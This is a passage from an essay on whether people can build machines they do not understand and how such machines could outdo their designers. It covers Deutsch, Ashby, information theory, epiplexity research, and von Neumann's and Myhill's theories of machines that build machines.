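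David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, defends the modest version in *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay for *Aeon*. He is sure that AGI is possible because of what he calls the universality of computation. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical process to any desired precision. Brains are physical, so some program must be able to do what they do. Yet he thought the field had made no progress in six decades. He wrote that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been (reproduced in Oxford Martin School, 2012).

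Deutsch's explanation is that the distinctive ability of human brains, which he calls creativity, is "qualitatively different from all other functionalities". Creativity is the ability to create new explanations, and he argues that nobody can specify it the way they specify other programs. A client who wants a program to convert temperatures can tell the programmers which output should follow from each input. But if the client wants a new explanation of dark matter, good enough to publish in a physics journal, listing the acceptable explanations would not help, because the client would have to create them first, and they would no longer be new. Deutsch concludes that programmers first need a philosophical theory of how people create explanations, so that they can tell which programs have this ability without running them. He compares hoping to build an AGI without such an understanding to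 hoping that skyscrapers will fly if people build them tall enough.

Deutsch is right that a list of answers cannot specify creativity, but his own example contains another kind of specification, a way of checking answers. Physicists can review a paper on dark matter without having thought of its explanation themselves. They can check whether it fits the observed motions of galaxies and whether it predicts anything new. This answers Meno's question about recognition in the same way as the problem of the square. Deutsch's remaining claim is that a search would never find a creative program unless a theory guided it. Whether that is true depends on how common such programs are and how good the search is, so it is an empirical question rather than a logical one.

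Marcus Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, applies Deutsch's ideas to recent models. He too assumes that AGI is possible, and he argues that the field lacks theory rather than data or model size. One of his reasons is that a language model's design fixes the range of patterns it can represent. Training selects a pattern from that range but cannot extend the range. He infers that ordinary training cannot correct a mistake when the correction would need a new kind of representation. Similarly, a pocket calculator contains knowledge of arithmetic but cannot revise it.

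Thomas's other main reason is that observation alone often cannot reveal causes. Someone with only records of barometers and storms could learn that a low reading usually comes before a storm, but not whether pushing the needle down would cause one. The same statistics could arise if the first thing caused the second, the second caused the first, or something else caused both, and an intervention would have different results in each case.

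The point about causes is a standard result, but it applies to a learner that has only passive observations and no assumptions about causes. A language model also learns from people's reports of their experiments, and a machine that can carry out experiments can intervene for itself. The comparison with a calculator is weaker. People think of new theories while their brains keep roughly the same overall design, so a fixed design does not rule out new explanations if it can represent enough of them. Thomas would have to show that current models can represent too few explanations, which does not follow from their having a fixed design.

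The dispute is also partly about definitions. Thomas defines an AGI as an artificial system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without limit, and he accepts that modern AI systems may be highly competent but have low intelligence. Deutsch makes a similar distinction in a talk that Clifford Siskin summarises in *Knowledge Creation and AI*. He holds that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. That claim is hard to accept if an AGI only has to match what people can do, because today's models can discuss almost any subject and write working software, which nobody could program a computer to do in 2012.

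### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that engineers will never reproduce human intelligence because mathematics cannot describe the complex system it belongs to well enough. That system is made up of the brain, the body and their surroundings. Its parts and their interactions keep changing, and energy constantly flows through it. People can make useful partial models of it, as meteorologists do of the weather, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that those models leave out too much.

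The blog post *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* replies that people often create things without understanding them, such as the internet and the global economy. A commenter objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical limit, which would apply however much people understood. The commenter explains that a neural network needs training data that resemble the situations in which it will later work. In the commenter's view, no data set can be enough because human behaviour has no stable pattern from which anyone could take a representative sample.

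The commenter is right that the argument does not depend on ignorance, and that examples of ignorant makers who succeeded cannot refute it. But the demand for representative data seems too strong. If general intelligence required a representative sample, people would not have it, because a child sees only a tiny, lopsided sample of life before she has to deal with adult situations that nobody prepared her for.

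Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a living brain copes with novelty in some way that no computer can reproduce. This contradicts Deutsch, who holds that a computer can simulate any physical process. They may be right that nobody will ever write down and solve the equations of a particular person's brain, and that small errors would soon make the simulation differ from the person. But that would only be a limit on copying people. A weather model that cannot predict next year's storms still produces realistic ones, and a simulated mind could likewise think well without thinking what any actual person would have thought. A machine might also do the tasks that people do in some quite different way, as a calculator does arithmetic, and then its makers would not need a model of human intelligence.

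### McGinn and truths beyond human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that some ignorance is permanent. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989) he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Rats, for example, are closed to properties that monkeys can grasp. McGinn believes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people are closed to it. People know about consciousness through introspection, but they cannot learn about brain tissue that way. They have to observe the brain with their senses, which detect only things in space, and he argues that no concept they could build from such observations would explain why experience exists.

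*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) discusses several kinds of ignorance that help show which kind McGinn has in mind. A person can be ignorant by holding a false belief, like a woman who wrongly thinks her brother is in Rome, or the politician whom Socrates questioned. King William III of England could not even wonder whether his country would avoid a nuclear war, because he had no concept of one. The philosopher Rik Peels uses the term "complete ignorance" for cases in which a person cannot grasp a truth at all. Later generations acquired the concept William lacked, but McGinn thinks no human will ever acquire the concept that would explain consciousness.

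If McGinn is right, people can still have Socratic ignorance about consciousness in general, since they can recognise that they are missing something without being able to say what it is. But his argument concerns consciousness, and it does not show that people cannot understand how memory, planning or reasoning work. A machine might remember, plan and reason without being conscious.

Closure also does not show that people cannot make a conscious machine. Since 1846 doctors have used general anaesthetics to remove consciousness and let it return, without an agreed theory of what consciousness is or exactly how the drugs remove it. If the property that produces consciousness depends on how a brain is organised, engineers might reproduce it by accident. Closure would make their success harder to recognise, because they would have no theory to check the machine against.

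### Whether makers need to understand what they make

Engineers had built steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of heat engines in 1824. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur showed in the nineteenth century that living yeast ferments it. These examples refute the premise that making something always requires understanding it, but they do not show that no understanding is needed. The first builders of steam engines knew and used the fact that air has weight. Brewers knew less, but the yeast did the difficult part. Parents are like the brewers. They produce new minds without any theory of the mind because they pass on a mechanism they did not invent.

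A defender of the premise can therefore say that ignorant makers only use mechanisms that nature supplies, and nature does not supply programs. Turing's 1950 paper contains a reply. He estimated that a program able to hold its own in his conversation test might need a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so the work would take sixty programmers fifty years, if they threw nothing away. To save time, he suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it.

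Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that a simple program could imitate it. A teacher would train the machine with reward signals, which would make it more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishment signals, which would make it less likely. He did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection, and thought it should be quicker because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a change to correct it.

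Turing added that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, programmers try to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought this made Lovelace's objection look strange.

Turing's own experiments were modest. He taught one child machine a few things, but considered his method too unorthodox to count the experiment as a success. Still, his proposal anticipated how developers make today's models, including the use of rewards. Deutsch could reply that a human child is already creative and that Turing left the hardest part, the child's own program, unexplained. Turing proposed to find that program by trial and error, guided by whatever the experimenter understood. Evolution produced one without any understanding, so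 a theory cannot be strictly necessary, although it might save an enormous amount of time.

Makers need a procedure that can produce the right kind of thing, a test for recognising it, and enough time and material to keep trying. People can have all of these and still, like the poets of Athens, be unable to explain what they have made.

### Impossibility, dates and caution

Ignorance of how intelligence works therefore does not show that AGI is impossible. Deutsch does not claim that it does, and Landgrebe and Smith rely instead on a supposed limit of mathematics. If McGinn's argument is sound, people will never fully explain one feature of minds, but they can still build things they cannot explain.

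Not understanding minds makes it harder to predict when AGI will arrive. Deutsch recalls that Turing expected people to speak of thinking machines without contradiction by 2000, and that the novelist Arthur C. Clarke expected such machines by 2001. These failed predictions don't show that AGI is far away, because ignorance can also lead people to predict too late a date. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. Deutsch himself wrote that a single idea might be all that was missing, because the genetic differences between people and chimpanzees are so small. In the talk that Siskin summarises, Deutsch says there is no sign that AGI is imminent, but such a sign would be hard to recognise if nobody knows what the last step will be.

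Forecasters can make some predictions without a theory. A brewer who knows nothing about yeast can estimate when the beer will be ready from how long earlier batches took. Similarly, forecasters can measure how quickly machines improve at a set of tasks and project the trend forward. The projection may fail if progress depends on a discovery, and it does not show which level of performance amounts to AGI. The reasonable response is to give a wide range of dates for AGI, including some in the near future.

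The case for caution is better, although it also assumes that mistakes could do serious harm. Makers who do not know why a thing works cannot tell which changes will stop it working, and they may find out only afterwards, as the navy did with its limes. Testing helps, but a test covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. Makers may also try to build caution into the machine's goals, but that raises other problems.

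Developers can be cautious without stopping work. Doctors used anaesthetics without a theory of consciousness by watching each patient closely, adjusting the dose and learning from the cases that went wrong. Socrates spent years questioning people because he knew he was ignorant. But an anaesthetist's mistake harms one patient, and other doctors can learn from it before they treat the next. Developers can deploy the same model in millions of places at once, so an error that nobody understands may do widespread harm before anyone can learn from it.

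## Where ability beyond the designer's could come from

People can make things they do not understand, but that does not explain how such a thing could become better at its task than the people who set it up. Sometimes the explanation is speed. A chess program like the one Yudkowsky described beats its programmer by examining far more positions than he can, which is no more puzzling than a crane lifting more than its builder can. In 1952 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, asked about superiority that speed cannot explain.

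### Ashby's chess player

Ashby (1952), in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, considered a machine that looks exactly as far ahead as its designer, so it has to win by better judgment alone. If both can see only three moves ahead, neither can follow most games to the end. Each therefore needs rules for judging unfinished positions, such as how many pawns a knight is worth, and the machine will win consistently only if its rules are better.

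The designer cannot write better rules than the best ones he knows, so Ashby used a random source to change the machine's rules, sometimes in ways that would never have occurred to the designer. The machine plays with the changed rules, keeps them if they win and changes them again if they lose. After enough games, the surviving rules may be better than any the designer could have written. A rule can survive even if neither the machine nor the designer understands why it wins.

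Ashby's question bears on the argument from design for God's existence, which assumes that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter in a 1981 collection of Ashby's papers, he concluded that a machine can exceed its designer in this way if it uses information from its own experience. Its true designer is then its builder together with the environment that sends it information. Like Descartes's reply about the flies, this explains a surprising effect by finding a fuller cause. But Ashby specifies that the environment contributes information, and the amount can be calculated.

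### The objections at the Macy conference

Ashby also presented the idea at the ninth Macy conference on cybernetics in March 1952, in a talk listed on ashby.info as "Mechanical Chess Player". Two engineers in the audience, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that a random source adds no information, and that trying rules at random is no better than going through them systematically.

The point about information is true only of the random source. Someone who knew every number the source would produce would know nothing more about chess. But the results of the games depend on how good the rules are, so they supply the information the random numbers lack. Ashby accepted the principle behind the objection, writing in *What Is an Intelligent Machine?* (1961) that people and computers alike can select better than chance only by using information they have received and processed.

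The point about systematic search is largely right too, but it does not undermine Ashby's conclusion. A machine could number all the rules that its memory can hold, try them in order, and keep the ones that won. It would also reach rules that its designer had never thought of. Trying the rules in random order has the practical advantage that the machine won't reach the good ones last just because the designer listed them last. With either order, the designer does not need to know which rules are good.

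The designer does have to decide what kinds of rules the machine can represent, and this limits both methods. If the rules can only assign values to pieces, no amount of variation will produce a rule about pawn formations. Samuel's checkers program, with its fixed list of factors, had the same limitation. The designer can allow a much wider range of rules, but most of the additional rules will be bad, so the machine will need more information to find a good one.

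### How much a win or a loss can select

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A designer who can only tell a win from a loss, leaving draws aside, can therefore supply at most one bit per game. Twenty games have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of results. If each sequence corresponded to a different strategy, the designer could pick out one strategy from about a million, even though he could not have invented it or recognised its merits on paper. He could not pick one from a larger set in twenty games, because some strategies would have to share a sequence.

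Ashby gave the general form of this bound in 1956. Selecting one possibility from N takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no signals, which is also the number of binary digits needed to write down the answer.

In practice, selection usually takes far more games. If the machine has a probability p of winning, the result provides −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information on average. That equals one bit when p is one half, but only about 0.08 bits when the machine wins one game in a hundred, because a loss is already expected. Luck also decides some games, so the machine may have to repeat a test to get a reliable result.

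Learning in twenty games, the minimum, also requires every game to rule out half of the remaining strategies. A machine that tries complete strategies one at a time may rule out only one with each loss, and could need about a million games. Twenty would be enough if, for example, a strategy consisted of twenty independent yes-or-no choices and each game showed whether one of them was right.

Ashby thought that testing parts separately was perhaps the most powerful way to shorten a search. He imagined a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. There are 100^1000 combinations, and trying one a second would take a number of years nearly two thousand digits long. Testing each component independently would take only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at the same rate. Most real problems are somewhere in between. In chess, the value of one rule depends on the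 others, and moving a rook one square can abruptly change who is winning. Ashby considered chess a misleading test of a mechanical brain because small changes in nature more often have small effects, which help a searcher tell whether he is getting closer.

### Amplifying selection

Ashby's 1956 paper, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", which the 1981 collection reprints, extended the argument from chess to intelligence in general. He held that solving a problem is essentially selecting the right answer, because producing possible answers is easy. A child doodling symbols might write cos²x + sin²x = 1 by accident. The molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, with their left and right turns read as binary code, spell out the same equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. Ashby wrote that a child who learns mathematics produces fewer equations, because he stops writing down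 the false ones.

He then argued that a designer can use a little selection to choose a device that does most of the selecting. A critic might object that a device can select only what its designer made it to select. He replied that a medieval engineer could have argued in the same way that no machine would ever amplify a man's power, since no machine gives out more work than someone puts in. Yet one stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal into a furnace. The stoker uses a little energy to release a great deal more, and energy is conserved at each stage.

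Ashby gave the example of a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000).

The example works, but the secretary's extra bits come from the directory, which somebody had to compile, just as the factory's extra energy comes from the coal. An intelligence amplifier therefore needs a supply of information from somewhere other than its designer. Ashby had already built a simple machine with such a supply. This machine, the homeostat, had four connected units, each with a needle. If the needles moved away from the centre, the homeostat tried new internal settings until the needles came to rest there. The settings came from about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, without working out which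 would succeed. The information needed to select among them came from the movement of the needles.

Ashby hoped that a similar machine could solve social problems. Its designers might ask for an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family, and the machine would search for an arrangement that stayed within those limits. Nobody could try arrangements at random on a real country, so he proposed searching in a model instead. The machine's success would depend on whether the model was accurate and whether the stated limits covered everything people cared about. Wiener's bottle factory failed because its instructions left out something people cared about.

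### Two bounds on information

Self-play seems to cut off outside information. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, started with only the rules of chess and other board games, learned by playing against itself, and ended up playing far better than any person. Two results in information theory appear to imply that it gained no information in the process.

One is the data processing inequality:

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

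Here W is something a person wants to know about, X is the data they have collected, and Y is anything they compute from X. The mutual information I(X;W) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. Suppose W is a car's number plate, with 1,024 equally likely possibilities, and a blurred photograph narrows these down to 16. The photograph has supplied 6 of the 10 bits needed to identify the plate. Sharpening it on a computer may make the plate easier to read, but cannot supply the other 4 bits. A second photograph could, because it would be new data and the inequality covers only what someone computes from the first.

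The inequality is therefore no obstacle to a machine that plays against people, since their moves are new data too. In self-play, though, everything follows from the rules, the training procedure and random numbers unrelated to chess. The rules already determine the best moves in every position, so someone who knew the rules and could calculate without limit would have no uncertainty for the games to reduce.

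The other result uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list itself could print them. For any procedure f that computes a result f(x) from x:

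K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

K(f) is the length of the shortest program for the procedure f, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on x. The reason is that one can print f(x) by joining the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f, with a few extra bits to connect them.

Now let x be the rules of chess plus the short number that seeds AlphaZero's random-number generator, and let f be its training procedure. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes, and the procedure is a short program. The finished network takes up megabytes, with tens of millions of adjustable numbers, but its Kolmogorov complexity can be little more than the combined length of x and f, because anyone could reproduce the network by running the training again. By this measure, AlphaZero has learned almost nothing, which is hard to believe given how well it plays.

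### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept both bounds but argue that the bounds measure the wrong thing because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For that observer, knowing how to train AlphaZero is as good as having the trained network. Anyone else would need thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips to get from one to the other. Secret codes depend on the same gap. The product of two very large prime numbers determines both factors, yet a person who has only the product would learn a great deal from being told what they are.

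Their alternative divides the information in data into structure and apparent randomness, according to how much computing time the observer has. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible data, and can generate samples, within a time limit T. For data X, they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the actual data once the program is known, since a program that gives the data a high probability leaves less to specify. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|. It is the amount of structure that the observer can extract. The remaining bits, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], are the time-bounded entropy, which this observer cannot distinguish from chance.

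A repeating string such as 010101 has little time-bounded entropy or epiplexity, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives every sequence the same probability. A collection of novels has more epiplexity, because a program can keep improving its predictions by learning about spelling, grammar and plots.

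Under these definitions, computation can create information. A secure random-number generator stretches k random bits into a longer sequence of n bits that no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can distinguish from pure chance. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if such generators exist, as cryptographers believe, they raise the time-bounded entropy by almost n − k bits. An observer with unlimited computing time would still find only k bits in the sequence. But this proof concerns apparent randomness, which alone would not make a player better at chess. The evidence that computation also creates useful structure comes mostly from experiments.

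*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) explains that an earlier measure, predictive V-information, also allows computation to create usable information. Finzi and colleagues object that this measure limits the time for using a model but not for finding it. They also point out that it does not separate structure from randomness.

### Structure from simple rules

Finzi and colleagues tested their measure on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and every cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, and so 2^8 = 256 possible rules. They used rows of 64 cells and trained neural networks to predict the row after 48 steps from the row at the start. For each of three rules, they measured the information in 100 million tokens of data.

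| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The networks quickly learned to predict the result | Low | Low |
| 30 | The networks made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The networks improved slowly as they used more computation | Medium | High |

The three rules are equally short, and computing 48 steps takes the same work for each, but only rule 54 produced much that the networks could learn. So computation does not automatically create structure, and a designer may have to run a process to find out whether that process creates any.

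Conway's Game of Life is a similar system on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules can produce patterns such as "gliders", which travel diagonally across the grid. An observer with enough computing time can predict the grid by applying the rules at every step, without knowing about gliders. An observer with less computing time can still make useful predictions by recognising gliders and learning how fast they move and what happens when they collide. That takes a longer program than the rules, so the observer with less computing time has more to learn. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this kind of emergence, and they expect a proof to be difficult.

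The effect did appear in a further experiment with rule 54, this time over 64 steps. A network that had to predict the final row directly extracted more structure as its compute increased. Another network wrote out the row after every four steps. Above a certain amount of compute, this second network suddenly became the better choice, and the measured epiplexity fell sharply. It had probably learned to apply the short rule repeatedly, so it no longer needed the shortcuts.

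This suggests an answer to the puzzle about AlphaZero. A short program could play chess perfectly by following every line of play to the end, but no computer could finish the calculation in a reasonable time. Players therefore need shortcuts, such as knowing what a bishop is usually worth or when a king is in danger. The rules imply which shortcuts work, but people can know the rules without knowing the shortcuts, as Turing pointed out about facts and their consequences. AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules and the method of selection, and the computation produced many shortcuts that they did not know.

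A learner may also have to acquire an ability that the producer of its data never used. In an example that Finzi and colleagues borrow from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a novelist can choose the murderer before inventing the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues. In their own test, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols from a table giving the chance that each of eight symbols would follow each of the others. The researchers showed a network only part of the table. To predict well, the network had to use the visible entries and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, and it learned to do both. The program had the whole table, so it never had to estimate anything. This may be one reason why models that learn from people can sometimes do better than those people, although the test involved no human data.

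### What epiplexity does not guarantee

A learner can extract a lot of structure from data with high epiplexity, but that structure may not help with a particular task. For example, a network could learn the behaviour of rule 54 in great detail without getting any better at medicine. The mathematical guarantees are also weak so far. Assuming that certain codes are secure, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length. This guarantees only a little structure, since the logarithm rises by just one bit when the length of the data doubles.

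Nobody can search every possible program, so researchers estimate epiplexity from how a neural network learns. A simple method plots the network's prediction error during training and measures the area between this curve and the final error. If the error falls a long way over a long period, the network has probably absorbed a lot of structure. This method is partly heuristic and typically gives a figure several times that of a slower, more rigorous one, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

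Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested whether data with more epiplexity make a model better at tasks it has not trained on. They trained a small language model separately on each of five kinds of text, including computer code, medical papers and Wikipedia. The text's epiplexity correlated at 0.88 with the models' average accuracy on seven other language tasks. Five models are too few to establish a general relationship, though the result is encouraging. When they used estimated epiplexity to choose training data for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, its average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing method.

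They also tried to generate training data using only a model. One copy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, wrote text to train another copy and earned a reward when the text increased the learner's estimated epiplexity. The learner's average score on seven language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7, but text from an unrewarded copy raised it to 76.0, so most of the improvement did not depend on the reward. There was essentially no improvement when both networks started with random weights instead of what GPT-2 had learned from human text.

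AlphaZero did start with random weights, but the rules of chess determine who has won, however badly both sides play. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, nothing outside the two networks determined whether a text was any good, which probably explains the difference. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports a related difficulty with language models that set problems and then learn by solving them. Stronger problem-setters produced data with more to learn. Larger solvers extracted more structure from the data up to a certain size, then less, because they began to memorise the problems. Rewards alone did not sustain the improvement over many rounds. Self-play can therefore stall even with plentiful computing power if the new problems stop containing anything the solver can learn.

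### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet's appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem raises a more general doubt about selection and learning. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only intelligence for particular problems.

Predicting coin tosses is a simple case. If all sequences of three tosses are equally likely, a sequence that begins with two heads is as likely to end in tails as in heads, so any method of predicting the third toss will be right half the time on average. The same holds after a thousand heads in a row, so in such a world nobody could learn anything from experience.

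In the reply to Chollet that MIRI published, Yudkowsky argued that this hardly matters, because people do not live in such a world. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which applies to a coin that may be biased by any amount. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at one half before any tosses, five sixths after four heads and no tails, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin really comes up heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate will probably get close to that figure within a couple of hundred tosses. Someone who knew the figure from the start would predict this coin slightly better, but would do very badly if they used the same figure for a coin that came up heads only 7% of the time. Laplace's rule soon adapts to either coin. With a fair coin, its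 estimate settles near 50%, so its predictions are only slightly worse than those of someone who knew the coin was fair.

Laplace's rule is therefore more general than a fixed guess, meaning that it does well in more of the situations people actually meet. Human beings are more general still. If heads and tails alternate, the rule keeps giving a probability of about one half, while a person soon notices the pattern and predicts almost every toss. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction, an idealised method, as more general than people. It considers every sequence a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can carry it out, but it shows that human beings need not be the most general learners possible.

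Chollet could correctly reply that Yudkowsky assumes the regularities he needs, but everyone makes this assumption, including anyone who expects the next electron to have the same charge as the last. The theorem also applies equally to human brains and machines, so it cannot show that a machine must remain less capable than its makers.

Ashby wrote in 1956 that if the good answers to a problem are scattered at random among the bad ones, a searcher can do no better than wander about. He thought such problems were rare after two centuries of science, since people usually know something about where the good answers lie. A machine can outdo its designer where it has enough data and time to find regularities that the designer has missed. The output of a secure cipher has no regularities that any realistic observer can use, so even the best machine would do no better there than its designer.

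## Theorems about machines that design machines

Ashby's chess player improved its own rules. A machine can also build another machine, and if the second were better than the first and could also build machines, people would need to make only the first. Good's intelligence explosion depends on a series of machines like this. Mathematicians have proved theorems about such series, and the theorems seem to contradict each other. They use different assumptions about the information a machine has about the one it builds, and different definitions of "better".

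### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966, edited by Arthur Burks), the mathematician John von Neumann started from two beliefs that both seem obvious. The first is that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over many generations, have produced far more complicated ones. The second is that machines make things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it as well as rules for building it. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter from a NASA study of self-replicating machines, gives a popular version of the second belief, that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars could make an assembly line.

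To find out which belief was right, von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. He thought about a dozen kinds of part would be enough, including girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and a device that welds two parts together. The parts could not be too elaborate. If a robot had only to insert a fuse into another robot to finish a copy of itself, reproduction would be trivial. His machine has four components:

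- The constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without following it.
- The controller, C, operates A and B in the right order.
- The description, written φ(A + B + C), is a chain of parts that encodes the steps for building A, B and C.

The controller first makes the copier produce two copies of the description. It then makes the constructor build a new A + B + C, using up one copy. Finally, it attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. The new machine can reproduce in the same way. If the copier makes three copies instead of two, the parent keeps one and can reproduce again.

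Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine uses its own description in two ways. The constructor follows it as a set of instructions, and the copier duplicates it like any other object. The description therefore doesn't have to describe itself. This answers some people's argument that self-reproduction was impossible because a machine containing its own description would also need a description of the description, and so on forever. Cells use DNA in the same two ways. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

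So far the child is only equal to its parent. But if the parent A + B + C carries the description φ(A + B + C + D), where D is some further machine, such as a calculator, then its child and all later generations will have D, even though the parent does not. The constructor can build something larger than itself because a larger machine only needs a longer description.

Von Neumann's construction lets machines pass on improvements but does not generate them. He pointed out that the description of a thing is as complicated as the thing, so whoever wrote the description of the calculator supplied what the child has and the parent lacks. Chance can also supply something new. A random change to the description of A, B or C will usually make the offspring sterile, but a change to the description of D produces a different by-product, D′, which later generations inherit. Most such changes will be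 for the worse, so the line will improve only if something selects the better ones.

From this he concluded that "complication is degenerative below a certain minimum level". Machines below that level can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines at least as complicated as themselves. He guessed that the level was in the millions of parts. He did not prove that this threshold exists, and he said that he did not know how to measure complication, by which he meant how difficult a machine's tasks are. He did work out self-reproduction rigorously for patterns on a grid of cells, each with 29 possible states, in a manuscript that Burks completed. But *Theoretical Background* notes that he left largely untouched the question of whether a line of machines can keep getting better.

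His construction still refutes the argument from machine tools, since it shows that a machine need not be more complicated than what it builds.

### An introspection threshold for language models

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a similar threshold for self-improving AI systems. They argue that such a system must be able to simulate its own operation, judge the result and change itself accordingly. They start from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. For every computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. A programmer can therefore write a program that uses its own complete text, for example to print it or to simulate itself for a fixed number of steps. Zhang and colleagues add a step that evaluates the simulation and another that rewrites the program.

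Kleene's theorem proves that such programs exist. Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that, in their formal model, a system without this design cannot go on improving, but the theorem does not prove this. They judge that current language models fall short of the threshold, partly because the models have incomplete access to their own workings. They also cite findings that models' attempts to correct their own answers stop helping after a few rounds, though some of these findings date from 2023 and 2024 and concern much weaker models than today's.

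Evolution poses a problem for any general version of the conjecture. Bacteria have improved for billions of years without simulating themselves, because the environment determined which variants survived. Von Neumann's copier also works without interpreting what it copies. A system may need introspection if it has to improve without any outside test, but AI systems that now do AI research can run experiments.

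### Myhill's line of improving machines

In his 1964 paper "The abstract theory of self-reproduction", the logician John Myhill took up the question von Neumann had left open. He defined a better machine as one that can prove more theorems. He showed that there can be an endless series of machines, each of which builds the next and proves more theorems than the one before.

A line like this is easy to construct. Let the first machine derive theorems from a formal system T₀, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. It also builds a second machine whose system, T₁, consists of T₀ and one additional axiom, which states that T₀ is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it. The second machine builds a third in the same way:

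T₁ = T₀ + "T₀ is consistent"

T₂ = T₁ + "T₁ is consistent"

and so on. Each machine can prove everything its parent could. It can also prove that its parent's system is consistent, which the parent could not do, because Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. If the axioms of T₀ are true, all the added axioms are true too. The machines need no random changes and no information from outside.

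This disproves the claim that a machine can never build one that proves more than it does, although the improvement is fairly easy to achieve. The designer of the first machine already knew the rule that produces all the later ones, so he could have written a single program at the start that used the axioms of every machine in the line and proved everything they would. The additional theorems may also be of little use to anyone who wants to cure a disease or design a chip.

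### Alexander's scale of ordinals

Samuel Alexander, a mathematician at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has proved a theorem that seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) presents it in formal detail, and *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) gives a simpler version. The theorem concerns ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite.

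The smallest infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Counting down from any ordinal always ends after finitely many steps. The first step down from ω, for instance, must land on a finite number. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain.

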